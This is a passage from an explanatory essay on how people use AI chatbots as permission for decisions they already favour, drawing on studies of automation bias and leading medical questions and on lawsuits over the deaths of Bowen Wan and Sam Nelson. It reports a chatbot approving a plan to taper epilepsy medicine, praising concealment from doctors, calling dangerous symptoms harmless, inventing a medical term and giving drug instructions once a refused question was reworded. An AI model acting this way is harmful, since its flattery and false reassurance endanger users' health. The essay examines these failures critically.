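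The difference in weights is less reliable than it appears, because a statistical model has trouble separating the AI's influence from the expert's own judgment when their estimates are close. If the expert had said 30 percent and the AI estimates 31, a final answer of 31 could come from either. The average reliance scores were much closer together than the weights, at 0.55 for agreeing advice and 0.49 for disagreeing advice.

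Other professionals show a similar preference. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students a mock AI system's recommendations about which patients needed what care. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own first diagnoses, and those who claimed more expertise were more skeptical of contrary advice. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that police officers followed AI recommendations that fitted their professional intuition. Even good explanations of the AI's reasoning did not overturn that intuition.

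An AI that agrees with a doctor's mistake can do harm without changing the doctor's mind. Rosenbacke (2025) calls it "false confirmation" when both are wrong and the AI's agreement reassures the clinician, and distinguishes this from cases in which a correct clinician gives in to a wrong AI. Rosbach and colleagues report that in Rosenbacke's study of doctors judging the risk of repeated ear infections, false confirmation accounted for two thirds of all errors, and almost none of the falsely confirmed doctors revised their diagnosis. They might have kept it without the AI too, but its agreement gave them no reason to reconsider.

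These studies fill in the table better than the trial does, and they partly support license. Their shared weakness is that they recorded what professionals believed rather than what they wanted. A pathologist who first estimates 30 percent has no stake in the tumor being 30 percent. It is also reasonable for an expert to trust advice somewhat more when it agrees with their own judgment, provided that the expert and the AI don't make the same errors. A study by Wysocki and colleagues, which Rosbach and colleagues also describe, comes closest to recording what professionals wanted. Clinicians deciding whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19 used the AI's explanations to justify what they had already decided, but kept to their decision when the explanations contradicted it. People using advice as permission would do the same, although these clinicians may simply have thought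 they were right.

### When people distrust the machine

Some experiments find the opposite of automation bias, called algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) defines it as discarding an algorithm in favor of one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm deserves reliance. It often follows a visible mistake. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites research in which people who saw a system err lost confidence in it faster than they would have in a human adviser. The same person could plausibly show automation bias at first and algorithm aversion after seeing the system make an obvious mistake.

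Aversion to AI complicates the test because it also leads people to reject unwelcome advice. Their response to welcome advice should distinguish the two motives, since someone looking for permission will accept it gladly, while someone who distrusts the system has little reason to value its agreement. People may also distrust a machine selectively. A doctor might cite the AI in her notes when it recommends discharge, but say that these systems make things up when it recommends admission. She has no settled opinion of its reliability, yet studies that average over both situations could record her as moderately trusting.

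### Why a yes needs some authority

Automation bias and license can also work together. Permission has little effect when it comes from a source nobody respects. If the swimmer had asked such a source, its yes might have lowered her penalty for acting without a justification only from 6 to 5, instead of to 2, and she would have stayed on the shore. The habit of deferring to computers helps give the yes its effect, and her prior leaning is why she uses a yes but keeps looking after a no.

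Authority can also change beliefs. DHInsights reports an experiment, led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, in which an AI classified patients as highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. The treatment was moderately effective in both groups, but doctors who saw the classifications judged it highly effective in the patients labeled as highly sensitive. In the model's terms, this is an information effect. A doctor who already wanted to give the treatment would have gained both a reason to do so and a mistaken belief that it was highly effective.

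People can also be penalized for defying authoritative advice against what they want to do. The evaluators in Leib and colleagues' punishment experiment, for example, were slightly harsher on selfish choices that defied advice. Hospitals keep records, and a doctor who discharges a patient against the AI's recommendation may have to explain the decision in court. She might follow unwelcome advice for that reason alone, which would look like automation bias even if she had checked the recommendation carefully and thought it wrong. A patient who gets an unwelcome answer from a chatbot at home can usually ignore it without anyone else knowing.

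## Leading questions and second opinions about health

The doctors in those experiments answered questions someone else had set, but a patient at home decides what to ask and how to word it. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 31 percent of US adults were using generative AI for health requests such as self-diagnosis and managing treatment. That figure doesn't separate people checking a doctor's advice from people who had no doctor to ask.

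A patient who hopes for a particular answer can word the question to invite it, or ask someone else after an unwelcome one.

### Searches that assume the answer

People often write queries that reflect what they already believe, and search engines and chatbots tend to answer those queries as worded. This combination is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already thinks. Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined it in 21 studies with 9,906 participants in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*.

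In one study, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was, and wrote a search term to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated each term from 1 (more about risks) to 7 (more about benefits). The assistant's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with how healthy people thought the item was. When the researchers chose caffeine as the topic, the correlation was only 0.13, and three quarters of the search terms favored neither risks nor benefits.

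Another study randomly assigned search terms to test how one-sided results affect beliefs. On a seven-point scale, people rated caffeine's health effects at 5.06 after searching Google for its benefits, 3.51 after searching for its risks, and 4.43 after searching for both. The gap between the benefits and risks groups was about one standard deviation. In a follow-up, people saw identical results whichever term they searched, and their beliefs did not differ, so the wording mattered because it brought up different results.

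Chatbot answers had a similar effect. The researchers showed 774 people GPT-3.5's reply to one of two opposite queries. The replies acknowledged the other side, and the one on caffeine's benefits warned that too much could cause insomnia. People's beliefs still differed in the direction of the query, by about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The effect also appeared for caffeine and in a later test with Microsoft's Bing running GPT-4.

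One-sided results can also change what people do. In a laboratory study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Fifty-two percent of those who had read about benefits chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36 percent of those who had read about risks. The students' beliefs about caffeine had also changed, and these beliefs statistically accounted for the difference in choices. The difference seems to come from the information itself rather than from students seeking an answer they wanted, because the researchers had picked the search terms.

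When people choose their own words, the effect on their beliefs seems much smaller. In a study of 751 people, beliefs about caffeine before a search predicted beliefs afterward with a coefficient of 0.64 when people used their own search terms, and 0.55 when everyone searched for both benefits and risks. Whether people's own terms leaned toward benefits or risks accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7 percent, so other factors led most people to keep roughly the beliefs they started with.

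In the food study, only 8 percent of participants said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out barely changed the correlation. People may not notice or admit such a motive. The participants had also picked something they were unsure about and had little at stake in the answer, so they may differ from a patient who badly wants to stop a treatment.

Leung and Urminsky then tried several remedies. Having people search a second time did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs, though only 130 people took part in that study. Asking people beforehand to imagine having searched for the opposite reduced the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87.

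Broadening the answers required no effort from users. When a search engine mixed results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" into the results for people's own search terms, their average rating of caffeine rose from 4.22 to 4.72. In a chatbot experiment on age and mental ability, 793 people asked their own questions and received either a narrowly relevant answer or one that covered several perspectives. Those who received the broader answers had more positive beliefs, on average, about how mental abilities change with age (3.98 versus 3.40). In both studies, people found the broader answers just as useful and relevant.

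A change in the average doesn't mean that people with opposite beliefs moved closer together, or that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. The study of 751 people is better evidence on whether they moved closer together, because balanced results there weakened the link with prior beliefs. Broadening also works on beliefs, so a patient who already accepts the risks and only wants an excuse could read a balanced answer and cite the favorable half.

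### How wording changes a model's medical answers

Leading questions are common when people ask chatbots about treatment. Paruchuri and colleagues collected about 11,000 health conversations from public chatbot datasets and used a language model to label the messages. About 23 percent of the messages asking for treatment recommendations were leading. For example, a user might ask whether a particular drug would work for a condition rather than which drug would be best. Users often asked these leading questions after an earlier question about treatment.

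Two clinicians then judged 75 of the leading questions. One considered the treatment inappropriate in 26 cases and the other in 28, but both did in only 18. Neither objected in 39 cases, just over half, so leading questions are often about reasonable treatments. In one of the worrying conversations, a parent wanted to carry out a medical procedure on a child at home. The model correctly replied that only professionals should do it, but then gave instructions.

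In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much leading wording changes a model's answer. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment in opposite ways, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged whether each answer said the evidence favored the treatment. Answers to opposite wordings agreed 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

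Opposite wording therefore reduced agreement by only about four percentage points, while nearly a quarter of the answer pairs disagreed even when the wording was identical. Some of these disagreements were probably mild, since one answer could count as "higher" and the other as "uncertain". But a patient who dislikes an answer may get a different one by asking the same question again.

Wording had a larger effect in four-turn conversations, where agreement fell from 78.4 to 70.7 percent. The simulated patient first asked how effective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's success and positive testimonials, and then asked whether it was safe. In the last message, the patient thanked the model and promised to go ahead "as you recommended", regardless of what the model had written. Real users could also cite approval they never received.

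A patient's stated fears usually did not change AI models' firm recommendations about unruptured brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that may or may not need treatment. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) gave 67 real cases to ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since overtaken by newer models. Each model read every case as a clinician's summary, as a patient's neutral account, and as the account of a patient afraid either of treatment or of going without it. In pairwise comparisons of these versions, 78 to 97 percent of firm recommendations stayed the same.

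When a patient's anxiety did change a firm recommendation, the recommendation moved away from the hospital specialists' decision in 18 cases and toward it in 10. But the models did not simply tell patients what they wanted to hear. Across all three models, adding a fear of treatment changed the advice from treating to waiting in five cases and from waiting to treating in seven.

Claude became less definite in response to the same fear. In ten cases it switched from recommending treatment to not committing itself, and it never switched the other way. A noncommittal answer may be right when the decision is close, but as in Hsee's experiments on elastic justification, uncertainty also leaves a frightened patient room to do what they already prefer.

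Patients also leave out information. In an Oxford-led randomized study by Bean and colleagues (2026), members of the public used chatbots for medical scenarios. Yun and colleagues cite it as evidence that models perform worse with the public than on medical benchmarks, probably because people's questions are vague or incomplete. Models may also fail to catch a user's mistakes. *When helpfulness backfires* reports that models complied with plainly illogical requests and produced false medical information, which a patient may not know enough to question.

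### Why patients ask a second doctor

Patients sought second opinions long before they could ask a chatbot. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that patients most often wanted to confirm or refute a diagnosis or proposed treatment. Some hoped for better news. At one neurology clinic, 59 percent of those seeking a second opinion hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. In a study of eye patients, 41 percent came because the first doctor had said that no treatment was possible or that their outlook was poor.

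*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reports that cancer patients most often sought second opinions for confirmation or reassurance, a reason given by between 49 and 81 percent of patients in the surveys it covers. Reassurance can work as permission if a patient already leans toward an operation but won't agree to it until a second doctor approves. It can also just relieve worry about a decision the patient has already made.

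Second opinions often differ from the first. In a US program that Greenfield and colleagues describe, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 57 percent of cases, clarified it in 17 percent and changed it in 15 percent. Across the cancer studies in Jahanzeb's review, second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12 to 69 percent of cases. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* cites a similar range, 10 to 62 percent, for various conditions. The ranges are wide partly because the studies cover different diseases. People who seek second opinions may have unusually difficult cases or good reasons for doubt, so these figures don't measure how often first opinions are wrong in general.

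Patients seem to prefer the second opinion. In *Seeking a second medical opinion*, a survey in Israel, 56 percent of people who had sought a second opinion said it differed from the first. Of the 177 who stated a preference, 91 percent preferred the second. About half of all who had sought a second opinion also looked for advice outside the health system, mostly on the internet, in alternative medicine or from a rabbi.

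The 91 percent has possible explanations other than people looking until they hear what they want. Nearly half of the respondents stated no preference. People who were unhappy with their first doctor had a reason to favor the second, and the second doctor may also have had more test results or specialist knowledge. If second opinions served as permission, we would expect people to prefer them more strongly when they were more welcome than the first, but the survey's figures don't separate those cases.

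In a Dutch study of 70 patients that Jahanzeb describes, 66 percent of those with advanced cancer expected a different outcome from a second opinion, but most found it largely or completely consistent with the first. The second doctor isn't always fully independent. In another Dutch study, cancer specialists said they kept quiet about minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. A chatbot has no such relationships to protect, but it often knows the first opinion only from the patient's account.

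Many patients are right to ask for a second opinion. In one study of breast imaging, the first review had missed 35 percent of the cancers diagnosed after a second review. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynecological cancer, about 35 percent of first consultations did not follow treatment guidelines, and second opinions improved care in 57 percent of cases. Among 188 lung cancer patients, the two opinions differed in 28 percent of cases in ways that could have had a major effect on the outcome.

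A later opinion isn't automatically better, though. In a US survey of men with prostate cancer, 71 percent of urologists' recommendations favored surgery at the first opinion and 91 percent did at the second, even though some of the men had low-risk disease. Because doctors are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, a chatbot would fail some patients if it either treated every challenge to a doctor as a search for an excuse or always sided with the patient.

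### Whether people choose advisers who agree with them

One might expect people who want permission to choose advisers who recommend what they already favor. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement on a decision from agreement on the reasons for it. In the study, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the option that fitted the person's values and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option.

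When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, participants chose the one who cared about the same things but decided differently 40 percent of the time. They chose the one who matched them on both counts 31 percent of the time, and the one who matched only on the decision 29 percent. This is evidence against a simple preference for agreement. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view if it rests on things they care about.

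The result could also mean that people were looking for permission to do what they already wanted. In one of the dilemmas, someone who cares most about family is deciding between a promotion and more time with their children. The third adviser recommends the promotion because the extra money would help them look after the children. If that person secretly wants the promotion, the advice lets them take it without feeling that they have betrayed their values. But the researchers inferred each person's favored option from the questionnaire and did not measure what the person was tempted to do, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

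The preference weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf. The balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points away from the adviser who shared only the participants' reasons and toward the one who matched on both counts. Participants could no longer see what each adviser would recommend, and they may have cared more about the decision when the AI would carry it out. None of the dilemmas involved the participants' own health, and a patient facing an operation might choose differently.

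### Asking until the answer is yes

A second medical appointment can take weeks to arrange, but asking a chatbot again takes seconds. Suppose that each try has a chance q of producing a yes and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one yes in n tries is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 20 percent, the chance of at least one yes is 36 percent after two tries and 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, after five. Someone who keeps asking until they get a yes will probably get one within five tries, even though 80 percent of answers are no. Someone hoping for a no has a 96 percent chance of getting one within two tries. If each remembers only the last answer, both will probably believe that the AI agreed with them.

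Tries are rarely independent, even in separate chats, because the same model is answering the same question. A model might nearly always approve of one plan and never of another. Suppose that half of all plans have a 40 percent chance of a yes on each try and the other half have none. The average chance on a single try is still 20 percent, but the chance of at least one yes in five tries is 46 percent, down from 67 percent if every plan had a 20 percent chance on each independent try, because asking again doesn't help with half of the plans.

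Within one chat, the model's input also includes its earlier answers and the user's objections. A yes becomes less likely on later tries if the model tends to stay consistent with its first no, and more likely if it tends to yield to repeated pressure. The illustrative figures below show how much this could matter.

| Chance of a yes on each try | At least one yes in five tries |
|---|---|
| 20% every time, independent | 67% |
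| 40% for half of all plans, 0% for the rest | 46% |
| 20% at first, then 5% on each later try | 35% |
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 93% |

There is some evidence that users can get a model to accept a false medical claim by challenging its correct answer. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials in which simulated users made false medical claims to five open-weight models. The models accepted the false claim 2.53 percent of the time when it was part of the first question, and 6.99 percent when the user raised it after a correct answer. Each user challenged the model only once, so the results don't show the effect of repeated challenges. The rate after a challenge ranged from 0.4 to 14 percent across models, and varied even more between medical questions.

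The details a user adds when asking again can also change the answer. In the same experiment, the odds of a model giving in to a challenge were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Models gave in less often when the user cited invented evidence than when the user cited nothing. A user may also add a relevant fact, such as a test result they forgot to mention, and a yes that follows may be a better answer. Counting repeated questions is therefore not enough to identify someone who is seeking approval.

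Repeated asking poses a different risk for people seeking reassurance, because they keep asking even after they get the answer they want. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of someone who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. A chatbot may soothe this person while also listing unlikely ways it could have happened, which can reinforce the belief that the fear deserves attention. If one answer in 20 were alarming and each answer were independent, a person who asked 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one alarming answer.

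## A patient who wanted to stop her epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 at 31, weeks after she began reducing her epilepsy medicine following a plan from ChatGPT. Unlike the people in most experiments on advice, she left a detailed record of what she wanted before she asked, what she asked, and how she felt about the answers.

The New York Times obtained Wan's chat logs from February 2023 until her death, more than 270,000 messages, and published a review of them on October 27, 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the same day. The review also appeared as The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). ИноСМИ's *Девушка доверилась советам ChatGPT о приеме лекарств. Это стоило ей жизни* (2026) is a Russian translation, and 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026) is a detailed summary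 in Chinese. Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, so English quotations from the logs are translations. Journalists and lawyers chose which messages the public has seen.

### What she wanted before she asked

Wan developed epilepsy at 14. Around 2021 the drug that had controlled it for more than a decade stopped working, and she sometimes had several seizures a day. Her doctors discussed brain surgery and agreed that she could no longer do her job at Amazon, so she went on medical leave. She rarely left her apartment because she feared having a seizure in front of strangers.

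Later, over about a year, her doctors raised the dose of another drug, lamotrigine, and her seizures fell to a few a month. Then, on her 31st birthday in November 2025, she learned that Amazon would lay her off. According to 凤凰网, she had to find a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States. She believed that lamotrigine slowed her thinking and speech, and she was about to face technical tests and interviews in English. Epilepsy drugs can have such effects, so this was a reasonable concern to take to a doctor.

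She had also adjusted her medicines before without involving her doctors. Her father, Qun Wan, knew she had sometimes done this because she disliked the side effects or thought the drugs weren't helping.

ChatGPT had already helped Wan do something similar with an antidepressant. In May 2025 she asked how the drug, which was new to her, would affect her work as an engineer. The chatbot suggested that she discuss an alternative with her doctor and helped her draft a request. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos of the University of Washington's medical center, agreed to change the drug but warned that the dose she wanted was probably too low to work. He did not know that ChatGPT had helped write the request. When Wan shared his reply with the chatbot, it suggested that she let him prescribe the dose he thought right and then start on a lower one at her own discretion.

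Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, quotes the exchange that followed. Wan asked whether she and the chatbot could split the pills into smaller doses once she had them, and keep this from her doctor. The chatbot replied that she could "absolutely do that", called it a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment", and said that some doctors tacitly permit it. Several medical professionals told the Times they had never heard of the term. This false information gave Wan a good excuse, because it let her think of deceiving her doctor as something doctors accept.

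### From a wish to a plan

In January 2026 Wan told ChatGPT that she wanted to take less lamotrigine so that she would speak better in interviews. The chatbot approved. As she kept asking, it wrote several schedules for reducing her dose to zero within weeks and predicted how her speech would improve. Early in the exchange, which lasted hours, it advised her to consult a doctor, but it gradually replaced that advice with praise for managing her own medicine. When she said that she distrusted doctors, it replied that their recommendations often come from a wish to avoid risk and might not reflect what was best for her.

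Stopping an epilepsy drug can bring seizures back, sometimes more severe than before. Poolos told the Times that, given Wan's history, he would never have considered taking her off lamotrigine, and that guiding her off a drug that was clearly working would have been malpractice.

The logs show that ChatGPT praised Wan for hiding the plan from her primary care doctor. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports her parents' allegation that the chatbot also urged her not to mention the plan at an appointment in late January. They say that at the appointment she declined a blood test that would have revealed how little of the drug she was taking, and that ChatGPT praised her for declining.

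Within days of starting to cut down her medicine, Wan described confusion and gaps in time. Once she was on the sofa with her computer, then found herself in bed with no memory of the time between. Some of her earlier seizures had been like this. ChatGPT described the gap as a "low-power mode" before sleep. She also had trouble reading, which ChatGPT attributed to her brain learning to regulate itself without the drug.

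In early February she told her father on the phone that she had cut her dose. He begged her to listen to her doctors, and she answered that they did not care what the side effects did to her life. Then she fell silent, and the silence seemed to him longer than in her earlier seizures. The next day she described the call to ChatGPT and asked whether the problem was perhaps not so serious. The chatbot replied that she did not need to worry so much about her health.

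The Times counted at least 158 occasions when Wan expressed worry about reducing her medicine. ChatGPT sometimes told her to consult a professional or trust her doctors, but it did not do so in many of the conversations about dangerous symptoms. Near the end, she asked whether she should go back on the drug and slow down. ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. It wrote that she "must persevere" even if her speech was slow and she slept poorly.

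Late on February 11, she sent her last message, about pain in her head, and ChatGPT replied that the pain was not dangerous. The medical examiner estimated that she died the next day, and nobody found her until February 14. The recorded cause is sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a term for the sudden death of a person with epilepsy when doctors find no other cause, such as injury or drowning. The level of lamotrigine in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest level considered effective.

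### Where permission explains her choices

The beginning of the story fits the license effect well. Wan already wanted a lower dose and had changed her own doses before. She set aside the warnings of Poolos and her father and followed the AI answers that supported what she wanted to do. Some of her questions invited a yes, such as when she asked whether a blackout was perhaps not so serious, or asked to cut pills without telling the doctor.

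Hiding the plan also lowered G, the burden of acting without a justification, because a doctor can't object to a plan they don't know about. The blood test she reportedly declined resembles the unclicked button in the wiggle-room game, although her doctor would have learned more from the test than she would.

However, Wan described her symptoms to ChatGPT in detail and asked what they meant, so she was not avoiding bad news. If she had wanted only an excuse, she would have had a reason to leave them out, as the swimmer left out the cold.

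The answers did much more than give permission. ChatGPT's approval lowered G, but its predictions about her speech could also have raised B, the benefit she expected, and by explaining possible seizures as something harmless it could have lowered p, the chance of harm as she saw it. It also gave her a schedule, which turned a vague wish into a plan she could follow. Removing the praise would therefore have left most of the danger in place, and a neutral reply with the same schedule and the same false account of her symptoms might have done her as much harm.

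The exchange near the end is the weakest example of permission. By then Wan was considering going back on the drug, and ChatGPT told her not to. If she stayed off it because of that answer, she was deferring to the chatbot despite her own doubts, which is closer to automation bias. But she probably still wanted to do well in the interviews too, so the answer may have led her to choose one thing she wanted over another.

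Unlike the swimmer, who needs permission only once, Wan had to decide every day whether to take her medicine, and each new symptom gave her a reason to reconsider. So she could have been using ChatGPT's approval as permission even though she kept asking after she got it. But she expressed 158 worries, which looks more like reassurance-seeking. If all of them fell between the start of January and her last message, she averaged nearly four a day.

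The sign that involves blame is of little use here because Wan's parents, rather than Wan, blame ChatGPT. But their claim is stronger than a typical complaint of this kind because the logs record her wishes and fears at the time, so nobody has to reconstruct them from memory.

### Why reassurance wears off

Clinical psychologists have studied reassurance-seeking mainly in people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick set out the standard explanation in 1986. Someone frightened by a sensation or thought asks whether they are all right. A reassuring answer brings quick relief, which makes them more likely to ask the next time. They also don't find out whether the fear would have faded by itself, and when doubt returns, asking is the only remedy they have practiced.

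The relief can be very brief. In 1997 Lucock and colleagues followed 60 patients whose doctor had examined their stomachs with a camera and told them that nothing serious was wrong. Their worry generally fell right afterward. But among those who had been most anxious about their health beforehand, it rose again within a day and remained higher a year later.

Repetition may also make people less confident in what they have already established. In a 2003 experiment, Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had people check a virtual gas stove repeatedly. These people remembered the last check about as accurately as a comparison group did, but their memory of it was less vivid and they trusted it less. Checking a stove differs from asking a question, but someone who has received dozens of similar assurances might also struggle to feel that any one of them settled the matter.

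Other people usually interrupt this cycle eventually, because relatives lose patience and clinics close for the night. ChatGPT was always available to Wan. She sent it an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025 and sometimes chatted for hours late into the night. She had told it she was starting to see it as a friend, and she was calling her parents less often.

The research only partly fits Wan's case. The patients in these studies mostly feared illnesses they did not have, whereas Wan was reducing a drug that prevented seizures and describing what may well have been seizures. Her worries may have kept returning because they were right. Therapists often teach patients with health anxiety, and their families, to stop repeating the same reassurance so that the patient can learn to tolerate some doubt. That would have been the wrong response to Wan, who needed to hear that her fears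 were justified and that she should get medical help at once. A chatbot can't distinguish the two situations by counting repeated questions. It has to consider what the person is describing and treat a new blackout as new evidence, even if it has answered a similar question many times.

### What she might have done without the chatbot

No one can know whether Bowen Wan would have cut her dose without the chatbot. She might have, since she had done such things before, distrusted her doctors, and had only weeks to find a job. She could also have found encouragement on an internet forum, or used a search engine to look for reports of other patients who had stopped.

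But she asked in January to take less of the drug, and the plan that followed reduced her dose to zero. It is unclear who first proposed stopping altogether. Without a schedule, she might have made a smaller change, or she might have stopped more abruptly, which could have been more dangerous. She had also taken the chatbot's suggestion to contact her doctor about the antidepressant, so she did not reject all medical advice. But that suggestion suited what she wanted, and she would have welcomed the same advice about lamotrigine less.

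The evidence that ChatGPT influenced her is stronger for her decision to continue than for her decision to begin. She wanted a lower dose before the January conversation, so the wish did not come from the chatbot. Once the symptoms started, she repeatedly expressed doubt and asked at least once about going back on the drug. Because she was already wavering, she might have listened if ChatGPT had told her to call her doctor or an ambulance, though she might also have ignored it, as she ignored her father.

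The timing of Wan's death, the low level of the drug in her blood and the symptoms she described make it likely that the reduced dose contributed, though they don't prove it. She had severe epilepsy and could have died while taking her full dose. According to a 2017 guideline from American neurologists, about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies suddenly in this way each year, and frequent convulsive seizures raise the risk. Even if Wan's risk on the full dose was as high as one in 100 per year, her chance of dying in any particular month would have been only about one in 1,200.

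The case cannot show how often such things happen, either. Reporters and lawyers learned of Wan's conversations because she died. Newspapers would be unlikely to report on someone who asked ChatGPT a similar question and then called a doctor, or who stopped a medicine without coming to harm. Wan was also an unusually heavy user with a serious illness, little company and an urgent reason to want a particular answer.

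### The lawsuit

Wan's parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three related companies in state court in San Francisco. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability, failure to warn, and negligence through the unlicensed practice of medicine and psychology. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* summarizes the central allegation as practicing medicine without a license by designing the schedule. The parents also allege that ChatGPT may have been less likely to refuse Wan because she wrote in Chinese, and that OpenAI's rules let users get a model to drop its default caution about medical advice.

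OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Wan had used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from the consumer app on February 13, the day after her estimated date of death. Pusateri said newer models are better at recognizing urgent situations, asking for missing context and giving clear next steps. He added that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care but can help people understand health information and prepare for appointments. Improvements in newer models would not settle whether GPT-4o was defective, and in these remarks Pusateri did not address what Wan would have done without it.

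That question is likely to matter in court. In California, a plaintiff claiming negligence generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted the day after the filing that no court had yet tested the claim that the reduced dose contributed to her death. By then, the case had joined a group of California suits over ChatGPT that one judge in San Francisco is handling together.

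Colliander mentions seven families who had already sued over GPT-4o and a suit in which eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading parents. At least three other suits concern medical advice. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a man who sued over advice on his mental health treatment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a similar claim of unlicensed medical practice by the family of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose.

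## Drug use and self-harm: the Nelson and Raine cases

Sam Nelson asked ChatGPT about drugs for 18 months and died of an overdose in May 2025, at 19. His family sued OpenAI before Bowen Wan's parents did. Adam Raine, also from California, had died by suicide a month before Nelson's death, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Nelson already used drugs and meant to continue, while Raine seems to have been torn about ending his life, so an approving answer could have affected him differently.

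### From refusals to drug plans

Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his chat logs to SFGATE, which published *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026). In November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much of a widely sold drug would produce a strong high, explaining that he wanted to avoid an overdose and had found little information online. ChatGPT refused and told him to see a health professional. Eleven seconds later he wrote, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

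PPC Land (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the family's complaint. From January 2024 Nelson often asked questions that began "will I be ok if". ChatGPT was still refusing to answer them on April 9. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, and his parents allege that this model began to answer under a rule to "inform, not influence" on topics such as drug use. In June the chatbot's memory feature stored a note about his drug problem, and later answers took into account his weight, his tolerance and what he had taken before. His messages rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 near the end.

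In February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine a "high dose" of one drug with another. ChatGPT told him it was unsafe. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", the chatbot gave him specific instructions, starting with "If you still want to try it". In another chat, which went on for hours while he was high, he mentioned he might take more next time. ChatGPT called this "a rational and focused plan" and added, "You're doing this right."

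Two weeks before Nelson's death, a friend used his account to report that he had taken a huge overdose. ChatGPT correctly called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours, its answers became milder. Nelson described blurred vision and asked it to leave out the dangers because "I don't want to worry". ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs might be depressing his nervous system, but told him the feeling was normal and would probably pass. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers and would have said the worry was justified.

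On the night he died, Nelson asked whether a second drug would relieve the nausea from the first. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take the second drug only if he had taken nothing else that slows the nervous system. It then listed a small amount of that drug as part of his "best move". The toxicology report showed that he had taken something else.

### What he needed the chatbot for

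Two of these exchanges look like requests for permission. After getting a no, Nelson asked again without the detail that had led to it, which is stronger evidence that he wanted permission than a leading question alone would be. He also asked ChatGPT to leave out the dangers, which is a more explicit way of avoiding bad news than not clicking the button in the wiggle-room game.

However, Nelson's reply to the first refusal, "hopefully I don't overdose then," does not sound as if he was waiting for approval. He was using drugs heavily to cope with anxiety and depression, so he may already have found it easy to act without a justification. Turner-Scott believes that he was trying to stay safe and that the chatbot gave him a false sense of security. If so, most of the harm came from what he believed about the risk, which is an information effect. Praise such as "you're doing this right" could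 still have influenced how much he took and how often.

### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

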